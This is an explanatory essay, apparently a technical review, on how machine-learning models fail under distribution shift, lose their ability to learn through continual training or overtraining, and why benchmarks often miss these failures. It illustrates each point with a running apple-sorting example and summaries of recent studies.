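In the apple example, the new photographs show that something has changed, but not whether the skin or the belt has become less reliable. Skin and belt now disagree on 500 apples in 1,000, up from 230. This could happen if the belt's reliability fell to 50%, or if the skin's fell to 50% while the belt's stayed at 95%, as it might if a new orchard's apples had harmless marks. In either case, each of the four combinations of skin and belt colour makes up a quarter of the photographs. The machine should follow the skin in the first case and the belt in the second. But a method that receives only the old labelled photographs and the new unlabelled ones gets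 the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one, however many more unlabelled photographs it receives.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric example of the same difficulty, in which no amount of such data reveals which of two features to keep. The formal results go back to *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010), which studied what must be true of the old and new data for adaptation to succeed. Even assumptions that sound strong may be too weak. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case in which P(y|x) doesn't change, the old and new inputs look alike by a standard measure, and the best model from training still fails completely. Something like this would happen if every training apple weighed an even number of grams and was good, and every later apple weighed an odd number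 and was rotten. The weights would cover the same range, and the correct label for any given weight would be the same as before.

Operators can't reliably estimate a model's accuracy under new conditions from unlabelled data alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary model, they can do so only if their assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine the new P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. No single method works for every kind of shift, even when operators know that it must be either covariate shift or label shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers models that return a short list of possible answers. It finds that, without new labels, guaranteeing how often the list includes the correct answer for each class also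 requires a restriction on P(y|x).

Methods that work without labels assume that the data can change only in certain ways. Black Box Shift Estimation can recover a disease rate because it assumes label shift. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) argues that extra unlabelled inputs should help when a model predicts causes from effects but not when it predicts effects from causes, and reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks supported this.

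A few labels can help a lot when there are only a few possibilities. Suppose someone at the packing house checks ten apples on which skin and belt disagree. The skin will be right on about eight of them if the belt has become unreliable, but probably on one or none if the skin has.

### "Epistemic Compression" and the case for simple models

A machine limited to the skin would have kept its 80%. Lukas, who works at the Charité hospital in Berlin, makes a more general argument. In fields where relationships change over time, such as medicine and finance, he expects high-capacity models (those able to fit very complicated patterns) to degrade most, because they also fit patterns that soon stop holding. He recommends models whose structure prevents them from representing such patterns.

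His main hospital example uses records from 68,546 intensive-care stays. He trained two models on stays from 2008 to 2014 to predict which patients would die, then tested them on later years without refitting. The simple model is a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of nine inputs that experts selected. The complex model is a neural network that uses every available numeric input. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is random guessing.

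| Model | 2008–2014 (training) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

The network scored higher than the simple model in both later periods, so a hospital that wanted the most accurate predictions after the change should have picked the network. Lukas counts the simple model as the winner because its score rose slightly between the first period and the last, while the network's fell by 0.194.

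It is also unclear how much of the fall came from changed conditions. A drop from a training score to a later score has two parts:

fall = (training score − held-out score from the same years) + (held-out score − later score)

The first part is overfitting, where the model partly memorises its training examples, and it would appear even if nothing in the hospital had changed. Only the second part measures the effect of new conditions, but Lukas gives no held-out score for 2008–2014. Time would account for 0.01 of the fall if the network had scored 0.77 on unseen patients from those years, and for 0.14 if it had scored 0.90. The two models also used different inputs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capacity from that of the experts' selection.

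The loan data support him better. Lukas trained models on 75,088 loans from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on loans issued up to 2016. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, fell from 0.720 in training to 0.681 on the last two years of loans. A logistic regression with eight inputs improved by 0.020 over the same period. Its worst score in any period was 0.674, so it must have reached at least 0.694 at the end, slightly better than the transformer.

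In an exercise he calls exploratory, Lukas then collected results from 15 fields and used an index to score how changeable each field is. He reports that the index matched the kind of model that did better in 13 of them. However, in the ten changeable fields he usually counted the model that declined less as better, while in the five stable ones he counted the model that performed better. He counts eight wins for simple models in the changeable fields, but by the later scores he lists, they lead in six, tie in one and trail in three. One of those six depends on Epic's early sepsis model, which may have scored poorly for reasons unrelated to change.

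He also proposes a "viability gap" to indicate whether a field has enough data for a complex model:

V = log₁₀(N/D) − B(ρ)

N is the number of training examples, and D is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the problem. B is the amount of data the field needs, which depends on ρ, the stability of the field's relationships on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative V means there is too little data. For intensive care, Lukas sets N to 50,000 and D to about 10, so the first term is 3.7. With his curve for B, V is about −1.7 if ρ is 0.25 and about +0.8 if ρ is 0.8, and it changes sign near 0.53. He gives no measured ρ for intensive care, and he says he chose the curve for illustration and did not calibrate it. The idea that unstable relationships require more data is reasonable, but a hospital can't use the formula to decide which model to buy.

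His practical advice is better than the formula. He suggests training a simple model and a complex one, testing both on data from changed conditions, and adopting the complex one only if it performs better by a meaningful margin. In his own hospital data, the network leads by about 0.02. Some hospitals might reasonably give that up for a nine-input model that doctors can inspect and staff can refit with little data.

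The apple example suggests that the model's capacity doesn't cause the failure. A machine that uses only the belt is exactly as simple as one that uses only the skin, yet it fails completely. Leaving out the right feature protects against the failure, but someone has to know which feature that is.

### Larger models and more varied data

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that bigger models are not always more fragile. D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images.

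| Average accuracy | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 52.0% |

BiT started with higher accuracy than ResNet-50 and lost less of it. D'Amour and colleagues cite several other studies in which increasing data and model size together improved robustness. BiT differs from ResNet-50 in both data and size, so the table doesn't show which one helped, and these are models from 2020. BiT was still underspecified, and on low-contrast images its copies varied more than ResNet-50's.

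A more recent result from Lukas (2026) is the opposite of what his own theory predicts. He trained models to predict income from census records of men and then tested them on women. The neural network's score rose to 0.88 under this change, while the logistic regression's fell to 0.80. The census dates from 1994, so the result may not reveal much about current data.

The apple example shows why variety could matter more than quantity. Suppose some of the training photographs come from packing houses where staff use whichever belt is free. Once these make up more than a third of the total, judging by the belt is correct less than 80% of the time across the whole collection, and judging by the skin becomes the best single rule. That rule is correct 80% of the time everywhere, however the belts are used. But a more flexible model might learn to recognise each packing house and keep using the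 belt where it works, so it could fail if one of those houses changed its routine.

Varied training data help only if they already include something like the change to come. Pixelated photographs still show the same objects, so a model trained on many kinds of image may have learned features that still work on them. Lukas is more convincing when he argues that some relationships stop holding, because clinical guidelines and economies change. No collection of older photographs, however large or varied, would contain the customer's new standard for rough brown skin.

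## Can training wear away a network's ability to learn?

To teach its sorting machine the customer's new standard for rough brown skin, the packing house would have to label new photographs and train the model further. That works only if the network can still learn. Loss of plasticity is a decline in this ability caused by the network's earlier training.

Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills during new training. After an update, a machine with catastrophic forgetting might correctly accept brown apples but no longer detect bruises. A machine that had lost plasticity would still detect bruises but would keep rejecting brown apples, however many labelled examples it received. Loss of plasticity also differs from a shortage of informative data, which control engineers discuss under the name "persistent excitation", because a fresh network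 could learn from the same examples.

### Two thousand tasks in a row

Psychologists described an early form of the problem around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reported the large tests on modern networks that later papers build on. The main test used ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 categories. The researchers paired the categories to make a long sequence of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and then classified 200 others. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except for those of the output layer, which the researchers reset. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

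On early tasks the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear network, and with some settings it did worse. A linear network only adds up weighted pixels and has no hidden layers to learn useful features, so the deep network had lost most of the benefit of its hidden layers. The decline occurred across many network designs and training settings. The networks were small by today's standards, though, and the researchers noted that a comparable study of large language models would cost far too much.

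A second test is closer to how a developer might update a product. The network started with five categories of image and received five more at a time, up to 100. It kept training on the old categories as well, so forgetting couldn't explain a bad result. At first the earlier training helped the network do better than one trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 categories it did worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. That loss matters, but it is much milder than the collapse over 2,000 unrelated tasks.

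A network can also lose plasticity when its environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction, using a standard reinforcement-learning method that rewarded forward movement. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every trial. Its training data still changed over time because the robot produced the data by acting, and its behaviour changed as it learned.

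### Replacing the least useful units

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The algorithm scores each hidden unit by how strongly it responds and how large its outgoing weights are. Periodically, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't initially affect the network's output. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while so that the unit has time to become useful. In the test with 100 categories, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

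This eliminated the loss in that test, and the network also kept learning throughout the long sequence of image pairs. L2 regularisation, a much older technique that penalises large weights, also preserved plasticity on the image pairs but was less effective for the walking robot. Some popular tools worsened the loss of plasticity, including Adam, a method for setting the size of each weight update.

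### Why a network stops learning

Under the simplest training method, a worn network differs from a fresh one only in its weights. Researchers have proposed several ways the weights could impair learning.

Training can make some units stop responding to their inputs. A common type of unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 3, where x is always between 0 and 1. The sum is never above −1, so the output is always zero. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to how much a slight change in it would affect the network's error. A slight change to the 2 or the 3 would still leave the output at zero, so training changes neither and the unit stays dead. In a test with 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, Dohare and colleagues found that up to a quarter of the units died. With Adam, a widely used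 training algorithm, the share reached about 60%.

Dead units are probably not the whole explanation. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tried a method that restarts inactive units. It helped moderately with image classifiers but did little for a small language model that was losing plasticity badly. They cite other work finding that the smoother units common in today's language models rarely die.

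Weights can also grow until each update hardly matters. Many modern networks rescale the signals between layers, so doubling all the weights in such a layer leaves its output unchanged. An update of a given size then changes the network's behaviour only half as much, because it is half as large relative to the weights. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, also halves. In plain gradient descent, doubling the weights therefore cuts the effective step to a quarter:

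effective step = learning rate / (size of the weights)²

With Adam, which largely ignores the size of the gradient, the effective step falls only to half. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) based a remedy on this in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They shrink the weights back to their original size after each update and raise the learning rate again from time to time. This improved performance on unseen examples in several settings, including image classifiers whose training data grew over time. The higher learning rate has to be temporary because large steps help a network discard old features but prevent fine adjustments.

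A third proposed explanation is loss of curvature. A network's error can be pictured as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error. Training moves downhill. Curvature is how the slope changes as the weights move, and long training can flatten the landscape in many directions. If the slope in some direction is zero and stays zero nearby, training doesn't move the weights in that direction. Liu and Mou summarise earlier work that links this loss of curved directions to loss of plasticity. They instead measured the greatest curvature in any direction, which stayed lower in networks that kept their plasticity.

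These explanations may overlap, and there are probably others. Dohare and colleagues found that Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made networks lose more of their ability to learn, even though the number of dead units, the size of the weights and the diversity of the units' responses were all about the same as under ordinary training.

### Can anyone predict the loss?

Before an expensive update, an owner would like to know whether the model can still learn. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) defined the quantity to predict as the share of the error on a new task that a given number of training updates removes. They also proved that some popular warning signs can fail completely.

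A simplified version of the argument uses 100 kinds of apple. Suppose a network's hidden units respond differently to each of 98 kinds and identically to the other two. A standard measure of the diversity of its responses would give it 99 out of a possible 100. The new task is to output +1 for one of those two kinds, −1 for the other, and 0 for all the rest, and the output weights start at zero. The updates from the two kinds cancel exactly, so the output weights stay at zero. The hidden weights therefore receive no correction either, and the network learns nothing despite its high score.

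Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are artificial, but the examples show that a measure that ignores the new task's answers can't guarantee that the network will learn the task. Their alternative, optimization readiness, multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its consistency across batches of data. They prove that a high value guarantees progress on the first update. In two standard tests, it was more reliable than earlier measures at ranking saved copies of a network by their ability to learn, even with 1% of the available data.

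The calculation needs labelled examples of the new task, so the manufacturer couldn't use it at the time of sale to certify that the machine would cope with whatever a customer might want later. Once the packing house had some photographs graded by the new standard, it could use the calculation to decide whether to update its old network or start again.

### When the world changes gradually

Most of the tests described so far switch abruptly from one task to another. Liu and Mou suspected that this abruptness caused much of the damage.

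Their theory uses the landscape of errors. Suppose a network has one weight, and the landscape has a deep valley at 10 and a shallow one at 20. Training has brought the weight to 10. Then the task changes and the whole landscape shrinks by half towards zero, which puts the deep valley at 5 and the shallow one at 10. The weight is now at the bottom of the shallow valley, and it stays there because training only moves downhill. If the landscape had shrunk by 1% at a time, the deep valley would have moved only slightly at each step, and training could have followed it from 10 to 5 in about 70 steps.

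Liu and Mou prove a general version of this for networks with many weights. They assume that the valley is smooth and bowl-shaped, that training takes small enough steps, and that it gets close to the bottom before the next change. They also assume that each new landscape is a slightly distorted copy of the last. This is a strong assumption because it means the valley is always as deep as before and an equally good solution always exists nearby, which may not be true when a real task changes.

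Researchers gave images of handwritten digits random labels, then replaced the labels with new random ones for each task. With abrupt switches, a small network's accuracy on its own training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When the researchers instead inserted 50 intermediate steps into each switch, fading the old labels into an even mixture of all possible answers and then fading in the new ones, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, with a minor loss after the 35th task. Switching in two large steps gave results in between.

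Another possible reason the fading helped is that it partly reset the network. Halfway through each switch, the labels carry no information, so training pushes the network to treat all images alike. But Liu and Mou also preserved plasticity, including in a small language model, by changing the mixture of old and new examples without altering any labels.

The result seems to conflict with Slowly-Changing Regression, an experiment by Dohare and colleagues. The network predicts a number from a string of ones and zeros, some of which flip one at a time at long intervals. The error still rose over time with every type of unit they tried. One possible reason is that the learning network had only five hidden units, while the network that generated the answers had 100. The small network could never match all the answers, so its best approximation kept changing and may not have stayed in one valley.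 Each flip is also a small, sudden change rather than a gradual one. Slow change therefore doesn't guarantee that a network keeps its plasticity, especially if the network is too small to match all the answers.

When Dohare and colleagues shuffled the pixels of their digit images only once every million examples, the network still lost plasticity, because each shuffle was just as abrupt as with more frequent shuffling.

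Tests with abrupt changes probably exaggerate the danger for systems whose environment changes gradually, such as a model of how people use words. Liu and Mou recommend that future tests control how abrupt the changes are. The severity varies a lot even among abrupt tests. When Liu and Mou shuffled pixels instead of assigning random labels, test accuracy fell by only about 10% after 100 tasks.

But a gradual change in the world can still reach the network abruptly. If the customer's taste in apples drifts for a year and the packing house retrains only at the end, the network gets the whole year's change at once. If the packing house had kept its old photographs, it could make the change more gradual by training mostly on those at first and slowly raising the share of new ones.

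### Longer training can make a language model harder to update

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large collection of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller dataset for a purpose such as following instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* whether more pretraining always gives a better final model.

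Researchers fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, that its developers had saved at different points in pretraining and published. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the other copy on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of general questions. Its overall performance had dropped to that of a copy with half as much pretraining.

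Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the differences are fairly small. They did not find this effect in a version with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In the smaller model, the decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens. If the point of decline rose in proportion to the number of weights, which nobody has shown, the larger model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens.

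To look for a cause, the researchers trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning, which also alters the weights, likewise did more damage to those models, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduced the damage but could also limit how well the model learned the new task. Even with the best step size for each new task, long pretraining eventually worsened performance on two of the six tasks. It also worsened the model's performance on its original pretraining text after fine-tuning on four of the six.

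The way pretraining ends may matter more than the number of tokens. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end, and Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that this leaves the model in a sharper part of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights alter its behaviour more. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage from fine-tuning jumped just when the learning rate began to fall. They concede that this evidence is correlational, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion weights. The length of pretraining probably matters too. In the small models of Springer and colleagues, the learning rate always fell to zero, and longer training still made them more fragile. But a longer run also spends more updates at low learning rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

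Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic because they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. By that account, overtraining mainly worsens forgetting. It still reduces adaptive capacity, which takes into account the harm done by each adaptation, because teaching such a model something new makes it lose more of its existing abilities.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

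Developers also train language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at a maths or coding problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this also makes the model lose solutions it could reach before.

Most of the dispute uses a measure called pass@k, which *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines as whether a model can solve a problem within k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A hypothetical example with two problems shows how a model can improve and narrow at the same time.

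| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Across several families of models, the trained version solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original solved more when given many. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, could add new ones.

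One objection is that a model can score well on pass@k by guessing. A model that guesses whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting only the problems a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts, which changes how some training methods rank. The objection weakens the case that the original models reason more broadly, at least on maths problems with numerical answers.

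Other researchers have found new abilities in models after RLVR. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that works with images and text on mazes. The original model never solved mazes with two or more turns, even in 512 attempts, while the trained one solved about 10% of those with two turns. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some became solvable, but the model stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, performance over 256 attempts rose above the original model's. That performance could fall when they trained on problems the model already solved often.

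*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses may occur because training settles on a wrong approach before a correct one turns up. They should therefore be concentrated on problems that the original model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, for example, eight attempts will all fail about 85% of the time.

RLVR can therefore both add and remove solutions, and the balance seems to depend on which problems developers train on and for how long. Pass@k is only indirect evidence about plasticity, because it measures what a model can solve now, and a model that has lost a rare solution might relearn it quickly. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur, so a model that no longer solves any problems of some kind would probably be harder to retrain if those problems became important.

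### When the loss matters for a deployed system

A model with frozen weights cannot lose plasticity in use, but it may already have lost some before release. The owner couldn't tell this from the model's ordinary performance and would find out only at the next update.

Even then, the owner can train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the usual way to add a large amount of new data. Retraining costs almost nothing for a hospital with a nine-input logistic regression, so loss of plasticity is hardly a concern there, but it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Loss of plasticity therefore matters most for expensive models whose owners keep updating the same weights, and it would matter more if models learned continuously in use.

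Cursor's coding model Composer may be close to that case. A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 updates a year, nearly as many as the tasks that wore away the image classifiers' ability to learn. But one day's programming requests presumably resemble the next day's, so the changes are probably much more like the gradual ones that did little harm in Liu and Mou's experiments.

Owners who expect to update a model could also save a copy before the learning rate falls, release the finished model, and start later updates from the saved copy. If Rofin and colleagues are right, the saved copy would lose less of its old ability in further training than the finished model would.

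## Why do benchmarks fail to show the problem?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule that researchers share to compare systems. Developers use the scores to choose between models, and buyers often treat them as a guide to how a product will perform. But a system with an excellent score can still fail after a small change in its environment.

### Averages hide concentrated errors

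Suppose two sorting machines each grade 95% of the test apples correctly. The first makes its mistakes at random, so it is 95% accurate on every variety. The second always misgrades one variety, which makes up 5% of the test, and grades everything else correctly. Then the packing house starts buying a fifth of its apples from an orchard that grows only that variety. The first machine is still 95% accurate, but the second machine's accuracy falls to 76% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 0%).

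The two test scores were identical. Breaking them down by variety would have shown the difference, but only if someone had recorded the variety.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proves a general version of this while asking whether claims of "general" intelligence can be made precise. Let μ be the mix of tasks a system receives, and let η be any number between 0 and 1. If the system fails at least one possible task, there is another mix that differs from μ by at most η and in which failed tasks have a probability of at least η. The difference between two mixes here is the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks. The proof takes one failed task and builds the new mix directly:

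new mix = (1 − η) × μ + η × (the failed task)

In the apple example, η is 0.2. The lemma holds for any system, however large or well trained, that fails at least one task. But it proves only that a harmful mix exists, so an owner can't use it to tell whether that mix is likely.

Majumdar's further conclusion that "arbitrarily small" shifts can overturn a claim of general competence is too strong, because it holds only for a system already at the limit of failure its buyer tolerates. If a buyer tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the system currently fails on 1%, then to break that limit a shift would have to move at least 4% of the probability onto tasks the system fails.

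A test may also miss the failing cases altogether. If they make up one case in 1,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

### Random splits keep the shortcuts

Developers usually pick the held-out examples at random, so the test set contains the same shortcuts as the training set. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, measured the consequences in a popular collection of news articles used to train fake-news detectors. Detectors trained on it routinely score above 98%.

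The collection contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A model can therefore succeed by recognising the publisher. Each article also has a subject label, and the genuine and fake articles share no labels, so a model given only this label scored perfectly.

Verma removed the labels, the Reuters name and thousands of duplicate articles, but the score of a simple word-counting model hardly changed. The model still did well when the 1,000 most informative words were also removed, because the two groups of publishers differ in style throughout. For example, the genuine articles often use "said" and the names of weekdays, while the fake ones mention videos and featured images.

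Next, the models were trained mainly on articles about American politics and then tested on genuine world news and fake articles from other sections. DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million weights, had an F1 score of 0.999 on the random split but 0.26 on the new topics. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the model flags).

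The two tests are hard to compare directly because 46% of the articles in the random test were fake, but only 12% of those on new topics were. The second row below is calculated from DistilBERT's error rates on the random split. The last column shows the results for a rule that labels every article fake.

| Test | DistilBERT's F1 | "Everything is fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 46% fake | 0.999 | 0.63 |
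| Same error rates, but 12% fake | 0.999 | 0.21 |
| New topics, resampled to 46% fake | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| New topics, 12% fake | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| New topics, 12% fake, best threshold | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The lower base rate of fake articles would have done almost no harm by itself. DistilBERT made so few errors on the random split that a larger share of genuine articles would have added hardly any false alarms. But on the new topics it flagged about 77% of the genuine articles as fake, and because most of the articles were now genuine, these false alarms far outnumbered the correct flags. The lower base rate therefore explains much of the gap between 0.69 and 0.26, but only because the model was already misclassifying most genuine articles on the new topics.

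Most of the fall in F1 came from the threshold, the score above which the model calls an article fake. The best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.80, recovering nearly three-quarters of the fall. DistilBERT could still rank the articles quite well, as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random fake article above a random genuine one, fell only from 1.000 to 0.965. Average precision, another measure of ranking, fell from 1.000 to 0.871. It depends on the base rate, although Verma prefers it and describes it as immune to such changes. Random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test and 0.12 on the second, so AUROC is the better measure of how much ability the model lost.

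But the verdicts that the model's user gets were nearly useless. Finding the best threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, which the developers of a real system might not have. Validation did not help either. Developers use a validation set, held out from the training data, to choose between versions of a model before the final test. DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995 because the validation articles covered the old topics. When Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, validation F1 stayed near 1 every time, while F1 on the new topics averaged 0.26.

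The simpler word-counting model that did best in validation scored 0.991 on the random split and 0.81 on the new topics. A developer who chose by the random split would have picked DistilBERT, which did worse on the new topics. This is the opposite of the earlier comparison of image classifiers, in which the larger model's score dropped less. The audit covers only one language model, trained in one way on a collection with an unusually bad flaw, so it doesn't show that larger language models generally do worse.

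Splitting the data by date doesn't necessarily expose a shortcut either, even though it sounds like a realistic test for a news model. When Verma trained DistilBERT on older articles and tested it on newer ones, it scored 0.992. The publishers had kept their styles, so the model could still rely on them.

The models did worst on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements. Their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than simply labeling everything genuine. Some of that failure may be due to length, since the statements average 18 words and the articles average 415.

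### Accuracy on the line

Testing models on data from a different source, called shifted data, often gives reassuring results. Suppose a researcher tests many models on both ordinary and shifted data, then plots each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. For many shifts in images, the points lie close to a rising straight line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, and *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) credits its measurement to Miller and colleagues (2021). Where the pattern holds, a model's ordinary accuracy predicts its shifted accuracy, so the better model on the ordinary test is also the better one for the new conditions.

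In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that models did about 11–14% worse on the new photographs but kept their ranking.

The pattern isn't universal, however. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict how models would rank on 29 shifted datasets without using any labels from them. One of its methods counts how often pairs of models give the same answer, and assumes that this agreement follows a line in the same way that accuracy does. *ODP-Bench* compared the predicted ranking with the true one using a correlation that is 1 when the two match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

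The correlation was 0.996 on a recreated ImageNet, but −0.637 on tissue images from different hospitals, where the models that the method ranked higher tended to be worse. On chest X-rays of women who were ill, it was −0.530. This evidence is indirect, because the method can fail for reasons other than a broken line. The X-ray result may also be partly an artefact, because everyone in that test group was ill, and a model that called every patient ill would have got a perfect score.

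Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods. Nine worked well on small images with artificial damage such as noise, the kind of images earlier papers had mostly used to show that their methods worked. On each of three datasets where a shortcut fails for one group of people or birds, at most one method worked. In one of these datasets, a set of portraits, most blond people in the training images are women, and models confidently misjudge blond men. When the researchers divided another dataset into groups with no strong shortcut, the methods they tried did much better, so shortcuts are a plausible cause of the failures.

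A rising line can also be spurious. Mattioli and colleagues turned census records into text, had a language model convert the text into numbers, and trained models on those numbers to predict whether people in one American state earned more than $50,000 a year. They then tested the models on other places. Many of the models collapsed, giving everyone the same answer. Such a model's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all the collapsed models that give the same answer land on the same point of the plot. The team found that these collapses could make the line fit better. A straight line fits two tight clusters of points very well, even if ordinary accuracy predicts nothing within either cluster.

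Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a benchmark with accuracy on the line may be misspecified, meaning it doesn't test what its users want it to test. The packing house's choice between a machine that follows the belt colour and one that follows the skin shows how this could happen.

| Machine | Ordinary test | Belt right 90% of the time | Belt right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the belt | 95% | 90% | 50% |
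| Follows the skin | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The middle test uses shifted data, but the belt is still a better guide than the skin. The machine that did better on the ordinary test also does better here, so the two points form a rising line. A developer might conclude that accuracy on the ordinary test is a good sign of robustness and choose the machine that relies on the belt. Only the last test, where the line slopes downward, would reveal the mistake.

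A rising line is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use shortcuts, because the shift may have been too mild to make them fail. But if the packing house will never face anything worse than the middle test, the machine that follows the belt is the better purchase. Whether the benchmark is misspecified depends on which changes its users expect.

### What a score can support

Even a well-chosen test on shifted data usually doesn't let the model adapt. Suppose two sorting machines each grade 50% of apples correctly under yellow lamps, but operators can recalibrate only one of them, raising its accuracy to 95%. A benchmark that doesn't allow recalibration scores both machines at 50%. Tests built to measure adaptation, such as ARC-AGI-3, are exceptions.

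Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to work out which conclusions a score can support. They borrow from validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what follows from the result of an intelligence test. In this approach, validity belongs to a conclusion and the argument for it, so the same benchmark can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A score supports a conclusion only together with extra assumptions, and broader conclusions need more of them. Applied to a sorting machine that scored 95%, their scheme looks roughly like this:

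| Conclusion | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| It will grade about 95% of similar apples correctly | The test apples are a large random sample from the same source, and the developers didn't fit the machine to them |
| It will do as well on other collections of apples | Scores stay about the same across those collections and across other reasonable measures |
| It is good at grading apples | The test captures what grading involves, covers the relevant kinds of apple and scores success sensibly |
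| The packing house should use it | The way staff act on its output reflects the real costs, is fair and has no harmful side effects |

The ordinary theory of held-out tests covers only the first row. The table doesn't include the conclusion that the machine could recover from a change, which depends on the further assumption that success on a fixed test goes along with the ability to adjust. The two machines under yellow lamps show that this assumption can be false. To support the conclusion, a test would have to change the conditions, give the system some chance to respond, and then measure its performance again.

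### *The Evaluation Trap*

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that this gap tends to sustain itself. Benchmark designers must decide what counts as evidence of an ability, and that decision depends on a theory of what the ability is. Researchers then treat a high score as proof of the ability in general. Developers work to raise the score, and the systems that do so become the standard examples of the ability. Eventually people understand the ability as whatever the benchmark measures. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its target once people aim for the measure. Kalaitzidis goes further and argues that the target itself changes.

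Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, who complain that current AI systems "learn essentially nothing" once deployed. They propose an architecture in which one part would learn by observing, another would learn by acting, and a third would decide when to do which. They would judge it by how many attempts it needs to learn a new task compared with a person, and by how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as a child does. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could pass these tests without learning from feedback in the way they intend, for instance because its earlier training covered something similar.

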